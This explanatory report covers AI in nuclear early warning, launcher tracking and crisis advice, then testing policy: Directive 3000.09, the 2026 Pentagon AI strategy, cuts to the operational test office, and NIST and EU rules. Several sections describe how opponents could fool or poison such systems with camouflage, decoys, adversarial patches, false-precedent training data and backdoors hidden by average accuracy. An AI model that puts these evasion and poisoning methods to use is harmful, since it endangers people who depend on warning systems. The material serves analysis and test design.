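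Even perfect software would have trouble with this task, because the launcher can drive away while the weapon is in flight. At speed v, after time t, it may be anywhere within a distance vt of its last known position. If each weapon destroys a launcher within a radius r, the number N needed to cover that circle is:

N ≥ (vt/r)²

A launcher moving at 40 km/h could be 2 km away after three minutes and 20 km away after thirty, so the area to cover becomes 100 times as large. RAND's more detailed model, which Geist and Lohn summarise, gives these numbers for one launcher:

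| Weapon | Number needed to cover one launcher |
|---|---|
| 475-kiloton warhead on a submarine missile, ten-minute flight | 3 |
| 100-kiloton warhead on a submarine missile | 5 |
| Nuclear cruise missile fired from nearby | 1 or 2 |

Even conventional weapons might be enough to destroy nuclear launchers if they can reach them within a few minutes. Geist and Lohn consider this especially dangerous because a threat to use conventional weapons is easier to believe than a nuclear one. They suggest that countries could agree not to base such weapons within a certain distance of each other's launchers. Inspectors could check compliance with that agreement more easily than they could check software.

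The same arithmetic helps a country hide its launchers. It needs to deceive the tracking software only between the last position report and the weapon's arrival, while the attacker must find nearly every launcher. Suppose the country has 100 launchers, and the attacker finds and destroys each with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The chance of destroying them all is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6 per cent, and on average five survive. At a probability of 0.99, the chance is still only 37 per cent.

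Decoys make the attacker's task harder still. If it takes three warheads to attack each launcher, 100 launchers require 300 warheads, and adding 100 decoys that the software can't distinguish from launchers would raise the number to 600. The chances of finding each launcher may not be independent, however. If all the launchers use the same camouflage and the attacker's software learns to recognise it, the attacker may find them all on the same day.

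The workshops didn't agree on whether AI could solve the tracking problem. One group, made up mostly of nuclear specialists, thought it could. Another, which included a prominent expert on networks that generate realistic fakes, thought states could hide their launchers by manipulating the input, because nearly all learning methods are vulnerable to this. At a later workshop, policy specialists preferred to attack the sensors and communications that supply the software with data.

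The experiments on patches suggest that the second group's view is too optimistic about computed patterns but reasonable about the other methods. Geist and Lohn cite attacks on image files, but printed patches have worked poorly from high altitude, so a country that relied on a computed pattern to protect its launchers would have only weak evidence that it would work. Nets, decoys and jamming have a better record, and they deceive people as well as software.

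The sea hides submarines from cameras and most radar. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, two former US arms-control officials discuss whether future AI could make the oceans transparent and what this would mean for the submarines' survival. RAND's figures for lorries can't be used to answer that question. A navy that wanted to deceive such a system would probably imitate or mask a submarine's sound, so tests on images are weak evidence of whether it would succeed.

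False detections can be dangerous even if nobody is planning to attack. If a country's software wrongly reports that dozens of a rival's launchers have left their bases, the country may think the rival is preparing for war and send out its own launchers. The rival's satellites would then show a real deployment, and the rival would have good reason for alarm.

### Advice in a crisis

In the other RAND case, an AI system has no connection to any weapon but advises leaders on whether to escalate. Geist and Lohn thought it reasonable to expect such systems by 2040, at least for parts of the decision. They feared that good results in war games would lead commanders to trust the system at least as much as a human adviser. Some participants couldn't imagine leaders allowing a computer to influence decisions about nuclear war, while others could easily see themselves becoming comfortable with it.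 Their views seemed to split by age.

Conventional forces have adopted AI faster than nuclear forces have. In 2026, US Central Command used a language model to prioritise targets in Iran, so commanders already have practice in acting on such advice. This isn't evidence that anyone uses language models for nuclear decisions.

A good AI adviser could reduce human error, but developers have no real examples to train one on because nobody has ever fought a nuclear exchange. They would have to use simulations and exercises, which reflect their designers' assumptions. Human advisers also lack this experience, as Geist and Lohn point out, which is a reason to be modest about what either can do.

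They describe three ways in which an opponent could subvert the system. Hackers could change data on the way in or out. The opponent could also corrupt the training data, and might do so without access to any computer, by behaving in ways that set a false precedent. For example, a country could send its launchers into the forest every spring until the system learned from accurate records that this was harmless, then send them out for a real attack.

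An opponent could also manipulate the input after training. It might move forces in a certain pattern, issue statements in a certain order or, at the extreme, choose missile trajectories that the system would interpret as safe. Geist and Lohn concede that this is harder than changing pixels, since attackers may not know exactly what information the system receives or which answers it can give. The opponent also couldn't rehearse the attack the way a researcher can query an image classifier thousands of times. Moving an army to test a system it can't see would teach it little and alarm other countries.

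Under one optimistic proposal, a country would share its AI adviser's algorithm with its opponent. Each side could then see what would provoke the other, and miscalculation might become almost impossible. Geist and Lohn acknowledge that the opponent could then go right up to the threshold for retaliation or look for ways to fool the system. They answer that designers should in any case build the system to stay secure if an enemy obtains a copy.

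That standard looks out of reach for now, since the Go program KataGo still lost to new attackers after nine rounds of retraining. Two governments might learn more safely from each other by describing in plain words what they would treat as an attack.

### Why beliefs can matter as much as performance

Geist and Lohn divide the experts at the workshops into three camps. "Complacents" thought that the tasks that could upset the nuclear balance were too difficult for AI, partly because it would lack data and couldn't recognise decoys. "Alarmists" thought that AI could make existing forces vulnerable, and some would have excluded algorithms from every nuclear decision. "Subversionists" focused on how easily an opponent could deceive AI, and some therefore expected more stability while others expected less. The workshops attracted people with an unusual interest in AI safety, so the complacent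 view was probably under-represented.

Spoofing could strengthen nuclear stability. A country confident that it can deceive its opponent's tracking software can expect its launchers to survive, so it can wait when it receives a warning. Spoofing could also weaken stability, because a country that thinks it can fool its opponent's warning system may decide that it could strike first and escape retaliation.

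The break-even rule for a conventional strike has a nuclear counterpart, which shows why a leader's beliefs matter. If launching on a false warning costs C, and waiting when the warning is true costs L, mainly in nuclear forces that the attack destroys, launching looks better only if the probability q that the warning is true satisfies:

q > C/(C + L)

If C is 1,000 and well-hidden launchers keep L down to 10, a leader would have to be more than 99 per cent sure before launching. If the leader thinks the opponent has found most of the launchers and L is 200, the threshold falls to 83 per cent. These values are arbitrary, and many people would argue that nothing lost by waiting could compare with starting a nuclear war by mistake. But q and L are both the leader's estimates, so a leader who believes the opponent's tracking software works will be readier to launch even if the software is useless.

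Doubts about the warning system can make a leader either slower or quicker to act. A leader has reason to wait if they suspect that someone has faked an alarm. But if they suspect that someone has silenced the system, the lack of an alarm won't reassure them, and they may act on weaker signs, such as troop movements.

The danger also depends on how the two countries' beliefs fit together. In this table, country A is trying to track country B's launchers.

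| | B thinks its launchers are hidden | B thinks A can find them |
|---|---|---|
| A thinks it can't find them | Neither gains by striking first | B may prepare to launch on warning, although A has no hope of disarming it |
| A thinks it can find them | A may risk a first strike, while B sees no need for precautions | Both have a reason to act early in a crisis |

The need for secrecy weakens the argument that spoofable tracking is reassuring. If B announced how it deceives A's software, A would correct the fault. A may therefore go on believing that its tracking works, attack, and discover the mistake when B's surviving launchers fire. B may also be overconfident, because it can't test its camouflage against a secret system that A may have retrained. With simpler measures, such as plain decoys or deeper tunnels, A knows that they exist and can take them into account.

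Russian behaviour suggests that governments respond to capabilities that opponents may not have. Geist and Lohn attribute Status-6, a nuclear-powered underwater drone that Russia revealed in 2015, to Russian leaders' fear that US targeting and missile defences could prevent retaliation. They also link that fear to Russia's renewed investment in large silo-based missiles, which would have to launch during an attack to be sure of surviving it. Analysts outside the Kremlin can only infer these motives, but Russia has moved in the direction that the calculation predicts.

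Beliefs can also strengthen threats. Late in the Cold War, the Soviet Union considered a system that would have automatically launched the country's surviving missiles if it lost contact with the leadership. It chose a version, Perimetr, that would pass launch authority to officers in the field. According to Russian media accounts cited by Geist and Lohn, Perimetr still exists and uses some kind of AI.

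Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz tested how more than 100 British members of parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public react to such a system, according to Fakti.bg's *Изкуственият интелект може да направи ядрените заплахи по-убедителни*, a Bulgarian summary of their work. Participants read that Russia had attacked Estonia and threatened a nuclear strike if NATO intervened. In one version, people controlled the strike, and in the other, an automated system would launch it after detecting NATO's intervention.

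With the automated threat, the public were over 13 per cent more likely to believe that Russia would use nuclear weapons, and the members of parliament were about 9 per cent more likely to support abandoning Estonia's defence. Schwartz and Horowitz call the effect significant but moderate, and many participants didn't change their view. Answers to an imagined scenario are also a weak guide to what a cabinet would do. Still, the participants reacted to a description alone, so a government has some reason to claim an automated system that it doesn't have. The opponent may then prepare for a system that doesn't exist, or try to deceive it.

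More accurate software could help in the long run. Geist and Lohn think more reliable warning would reduce the risk of a country retaliating by mistake, and better intelligence would make a secret attack harder to prepare. But they add conditions that rivals seldom meet, including equal access to the technology and peaceful intentions. Workshop participants agreed that the riskiest time would come just after AI first made a new capability possible, when neither side yet understood how it could fail.

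### What governments have promised

Several governments have promised that people will control the use of nuclear weapons, but their promises cover different parts of the process. On 16 November 2024, China and the United States affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". France and Britain promise human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" such decisions, as the United States did with them in 2022.

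Under the narrower US-Chinese wording, software could filter the satellite data, discard some tracks, rank the rest and draft the briefing, as long as a person made the final decision. The French and British wording also covers earlier steps such as missile warning, which plainly informs a decision to launch. But it doesn't define which actions are critical or how much a person must do to be involved, so an officer who confirms a computer's assessment in ten seconds might satisfy it.

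In its resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (1 December 2025), the UN General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies saying that these systems will not initiate decisions on nuclear use by themselves. The resolution is broader than the US-Chinese affirmation because it covers whole systems as well as the final decision. But it doesn't mention early warning by name, and such resolutions aren't legally binding.

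The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that every nuclear-armed state opposed it or abstained. The United States had already voted against it in committee (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The US delegation said a related resolution on military AI could lead to a global regime with central control over the technology. A vote against the nuclear resolution therefore does not necessarily indicate support for automated launch, and the 2024 US affirmation with China is evidence against such support.

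Diplomacy in late 2026 did little to address the use of AI in nuclear early warning. On 19 November, the leaders of China, Russia and the United States promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but the full text in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) doesn't mention AI. On 4 December, the 75 parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons called for human control and specifically mentioned early-warning systems, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away from the conference.

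*AI and Nuclear Command* (Arms Control Association, 2026) argues that agreements must turn the general principle of human control into operational safeguards. The principle alone leaves most of the chain leading to a launch decision unprotected. *Will Artificial Intelligence Undermine Nuclear Stability?* (Lohn and Geist, 2018) points out that AI could make nuclear war more likely without ever controlling a weapon. People kept control of the launch decision in all three Cold War alarms, but the officers in 1979 also needed a way to reach the sensors without going through the faulty computer. None of these commitments explicitly guarantees such access.

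## Testing and official requirements

People can't judge how far to trust a detector unless someone has measured how often an opponent can fool it. Developers usually report accuracy on held-out data instead, meaning examples they collected with the training data but didn't train on.

In *AI Security*, Siva Kumar and Anderson describe an experimental US Air Force system for detecting surface-to-surface missiles. It was about 90 per cent accurate at first, but an Air Force official put its accuracy in field testing at "maybe about 25 percent". The system had learned from images of missiles at an oblique angle and failed on vertical ones. This account is second-hand and doesn't give the number of images. The Air Force never deployed the system.

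A high average can hide such a failure, or a backdoor whose trigger is rare in the test pictures. Suppose that 97 per cent of the pictures show oblique missiles and 3 per cent show vertical ones, and that the detector gets 92 per cent of the oblique missiles right but only 25 per cent of the vertical ones (the numbers are invented). The average is 90 per cent, but if an opponent fires every missile vertically, the detector will be right only 25 per cent of the time. An adversarial patch does not affect the average at all, because no held-out picture contains one.

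### What a useful test measures

A useful test needs an attacker who adapts. The retrained versions of KataGo beat every old attacker in most games but still lost to new ones, so a test team should study each defence, attack it, and use the results to improve the attack. The team should report the success rate of its best attack and how much time, computing power and access the attack required. Without those details, a 5 per cent success rate could mean the system is strong or the attackers gave up early.

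The team also has to test the attack through the real sensor, because RAND's patches worked in image files but failed when viewed from a drone. The team should include plain controls, such as a tarpaulin or a random pattern, to find out whether a computed pattern works any better.

Finally, the test should continue until an operator decides what to do. For a false alert:

P(wrong decision) = P(false alert) × P(operator accepts it, given that it is false)

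If an attack produces a false alert in 40 per cent of trials and operators reject three quarters of those alerts, 10 per cent of trials end in a wrong decision. If the attack hides a real launcher in 40 per cent of trials, operators have nothing to reject, and the rate of wrong decisions stays near 40 per cent unless they look at the raw images. Kunertova concludes that people are more vulnerable than an AI system's data, algorithms or computing power, which is another reason to include operators in the tests. They should have a normal workload and shouldn't know which alerts are fake.

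Such tests need many trials. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an attack succeeds less than 1 per cent of the time, a team needs 299 independent trials in which the system resists the attack every time. This figure comes from the same calculation that gave an upper limit of 13.3 per cent for the 21 failed decals. Nearly identical frames from one flight don't count as separate trials, so the test could require hundreds of flights, and the result would apply only to the attacks that the team tried.

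David Evans, a computer security professor, told Siva Kumar and Anderson that an attack on an operating system's protections should succeed less than once in 400 million attempts. Proving this by testing alone would take about 1.2 billion attempts. Designers of secure software can also use mathematical analysis, but the proofs available for image models cover only narrow kinds of change to an image. The comparison sets a somewhat harsh standard for military detectors, because an opponent using paint to fool them gets far fewer attempts than a hacker.

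### The Pentagon's test sequence

The main US policy on testing weapons that select or pursue targets is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It sets out a sequence of tests and reviews:

1. Before formal development, senior officials review the design and the test plan. The plan must cover realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do, and the standard depends on how much harm an unintended attack could cause.
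2. Developers test the hardware and software, including against repeated cyberattacks, and look for behaviour that nobody anticipated. They also check that any AI meets its design requirements for robustness.
3. Testers confirm that developers can quickly reprogram the system using new data.
4. Operational tests must give enough confidence that the weapon works against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures".
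5. Before the weapon enters service, senior officials review the results and the operators' training. They also check that someone will monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use.
6. After that, developers test each software change to make sure it hasn't weakened critical safety features. If the expected enemy countermeasures change substantially, the weapon may need a new senior review.

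Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without further human action, and only some of them need the senior reviews. A US drone with the target lock used in Ukraine would count as semi-autonomous because an operator picks the target, so it would need the tests but not the reviews. Supervised systems that defend bases and ships against missiles are also exempt from the reviews.

The directive requires military services to design the AI in these weapons to be resilient "against adversarial attacks and spoofing". Its definition of failure includes spoofing and decoys, so a weapon that attacks the wrong target because of a decoy has failed even if its software ran as written. However, the directive requires only that unintended attacks stay at "acceptable levels". It leaves officials to set the maximum error rate, the number of trials and what the test team may know about the model.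 A test that uses a weak attack by an uninformed team might therefore satisfy it.

### Systems that only advise

Directive 3000.09 does not apply to unarmed platforms or to "systems that are not weapon systems". It does cover software within a weapon that points out or ranks targets for an operator. Maven supplies information for many weapons but is not part of any one of them, so it probably falls outside the directive. Software that tracks ships or identifies speakers is even less likely to be covered. Yet advice alone nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship, and experts cited by Hindustan Times said the government has no common standard for checking such advice.

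The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, has a separate AI strategy that does cover systems that only advise. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed it on 9 January 2026. One of its projects develops AI agents for decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". But the strategy prioritizes speed, and it requires staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

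The strategy lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate where they slow fielding. It also calls for users to get the latest commercial models within 30 days of public release. Officials must measure how quickly they deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions, but not how well it resists deception. One project, Swarm Forge, will test ways of fighting AI-enabled forces, which could reveal useful spoofing methods.

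The strategy also creates a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. Directive 3000.09 is departmental policy, not statute, so the board might be able to waive even the weapons tests that the directive requires. The directive's own waiver, for urgent military need, covers only the senior reviews. It is not publicly known whether the board has waived any test against spoofing.

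In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline had passed by the end of September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have announced a new version. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls for fielded systems to be "robust, steerable, controllable" but does not define a test for any of these. According to MeriTalk, the memorandum also ordered a policy on AI in national security systems generally. Depending on its wording, that policy could cover software that only advises.

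NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries a Bloomberg report on a revised targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 but hasn't published. The doctrine foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal problems, but it doesn't supply the ethical guidelines it calls necessary. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions.

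### Cuts to the operational test office

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun failed its tests. The office checks whether major weapons work in realistic combat conditions. Under Directive 3000.09, it also judges whether tests of the autonomous weapons it oversees accounted for enemy action.

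In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to "immediately eliminate" functions that were redundant or not required by law, according to DefenseScoop. He limited it to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. It previously had 94 staff, 82 of them civilians. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by Congress's watchdog agency, gives the number of authorised civilian posts, which can include vacancies:

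| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The office has regained some posts but has about half as many as before. Its cyber team is almost back to its earlier size, while the land team has lost nearly three quarters of its posts. If the land team is responsible for detectors of tanks and trucks, fewer specialists are now available to question how developers tested those detectors against camouflage and decoys.

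The office oversaw 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 and 173 in fiscal 2025. The average load still rose from about 3.0 programmes per civilian post to 3.8, if the list was the same length in January 2026. GAO notes that several factors shortened the list, so the staff cuts may not explain all of the drop.

A letter from members of Congress who oppose the cuts, released by Senator Warren's office (2026) in August, quotes further GAO findings that some staff now oversee weapons outside their expertise and that staff lost access to a central store of test data for about two months. The letter puts the original number of civilian posts at 126, which doesn't match GAO's table. It also says that only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a faster purchasing route were on the test office's list in February 2026. Directive 3000.09 requires testing on every purchasing route, but the test office has no regular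 independent view of most programmes on this one.

The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to request a budget "sufficient to enable the Director to fulfill the duties" set by law. According to the letter, the cuts do not meet that requirement. The law also requires an unclassified version of the office's annual report for Congress, but by 31 July all past unclassified reports had disappeared from the office's website. Without them, outsiders are less likely to learn whether a weapon's tests included deception.

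Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025) quotes former officials who thought the cuts might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety, since the military services still run their own tests. Former officials quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* saw a tradeoff between faster fielding and independent oversight. Losing a second opinion matters more for deception than for ordinary faults, because a service that designed its own test attacks may have no reason to look for attacks it missed.

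### Supplier checks

Pentagon buyers also have to judge models and software that outsiders built. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy* describes an instruction, effective in September 2026, that covers purchased and custom software. The instruction requires programmes to keep a software bill of materials (a list of every component) and to assess outside components for security, trustworthiness and possible foreign influence.

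These checks can expose a suspicious supplier or an altered library. But a parts list wouldn't reveal a backdoor in a model's weights, because a clean model and a poisoned one can have the same components. To investigate poisoning, a buyer also needs to know where the training data and any base model came from.

The Pentagon's instruction requires a record of "models, versions, and significant datasets" when developers use AI to write or test software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A similar record for every vehicle detector would help investigators trace a backdoor, but it couldn't prove that the data were clean.

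### NIST, NATO and the EU

NIST publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, most recently revised in 2025. It classifies attacks by the type of model, the stage at which the attacker acts, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. For example, it counts any change to a finished model's input as evasion and treats poisoning as a separate category. Test teams can use the taxonomy as a checklist and a common vocabulary for reporting what they tried.

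The taxonomy also reviews defences and their limits, but it is voluntary guidance and does not set pass marks, numbers of trials or procedures for outdoor tests. False navigation signals and good decoys fit poorly into it, because they deceive the sensor or the observer rather than exploit a model. A team that tested only the attacks in the taxonomy could miss the deceptions that have worked best in war.

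NATO's 2021 principles for military AI call for testing throughout a system's life, in terms close to the Pentagon's. They don't set a standard for resisting deception either. Kunertova recommends that NATO judge AI by military objectives instead of abstract benchmarks and keep rehearsed backup systems for passing on information. She also advises hiding how sensitive AI works from opponents, as long as NATO can still hold its own users to account. Publishing detailed test results would conflict with that advice, so independent testers need access to secret material. In the United States, GAO found that the test office lacked enough secure workspace for such work.

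China submitted a position paper on military AI to a UN arms-control conference in 2021. The paper sets out principles for governments rather than a test standard, so it doesn't show how Chinese forces check their systems against spoofing.

The EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on the use, so it doesn't cover a military detector that a company adapts for civilian policing. Face recognition at a civilian border post may count as high-risk under the Act, which requires such systems to be resilient to poisoned data and adversarial examples. The Act could therefore require an EU country to protect a passport gate against spoofing, but not its army's targeting software.

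### Fielding early or testing first

Hegseth argues for speed because a late system can also lead to deaths. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him as saying that barriers in areas such as testing "are now treated as operational risks". The Department of War wants to give operators AI systems, gather feedback within days and update the systems faster than an enemy can adapt.

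The painted trucks in Ukraine give this argument some support, because developers could hardly have tested against swirls before crews painted them. KataGo's new weaknesses also suggest that a long test won't find every attack. But the strategy's evidence is the success of competition among commercial AI companies, whose customers complain when a product fails. An enemy who has found a way to hide trucks will keep quiet about it.

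The Air Force's missile detector is good evidence for testing first, since field tests exposed the failure before anyone relied on the system. The Patriot shootdowns show the harm that can result when a flaw is discovered in use. According to Senator Warren's office, GAO warned that the cuts to the test office raise the risk of weapons reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls". The warning is about weapons in general, and GAO hasn't shown that an AI system has already reached troops with such shortfalls.

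A simple calculation shows when each side is right. Suppose that testing takes M days and each day of delay costs b. The system has a serious flaw with probability p, and testing would find it with probability q. If troops use the flawed system, it does harm h a day until they notice after D days. Testing first is better if:

p × q × h × D > b × M

With the invented values p = 0.3, q = 0.5, h = 5, b = 1 and M = 60, the right side is 60. If troops notice the flaw after 10 days, the left side is 7.5, and fielding the system now is better. If they need 100 days, the left side is 75, and testing first is better. Early fielding therefore suits a jammer whose failures are obvious the same day. It suits a target detector much less, because troops get no alert when it misses a hidden launcher, and a wrong strike can't be undone.

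GAO's and Hegseth's positions on testing are closer than they sound. In December 2025, GAO criticised Pentagon test policies for not reflecting practices such as involving testers early, and it favours quick, repeated tests over one long test at the end. In his September 2026 memo on counter-drone systems, Hegseth tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay but still makes interim approvals depend on tests. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, officials will issue temporary or conditional approvals when testing indicates low or manageable risk.

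Commanders could introduce targeting software in a similar way, by running it alongside the existing process without acting on its advice. During that period, a red team could attack the software, and analysts could compare the software's reports with their own. This would produce the field data Hegseth wants at a stage when a false report could not lead to a strike, but analysts would have to do much of the work twice.
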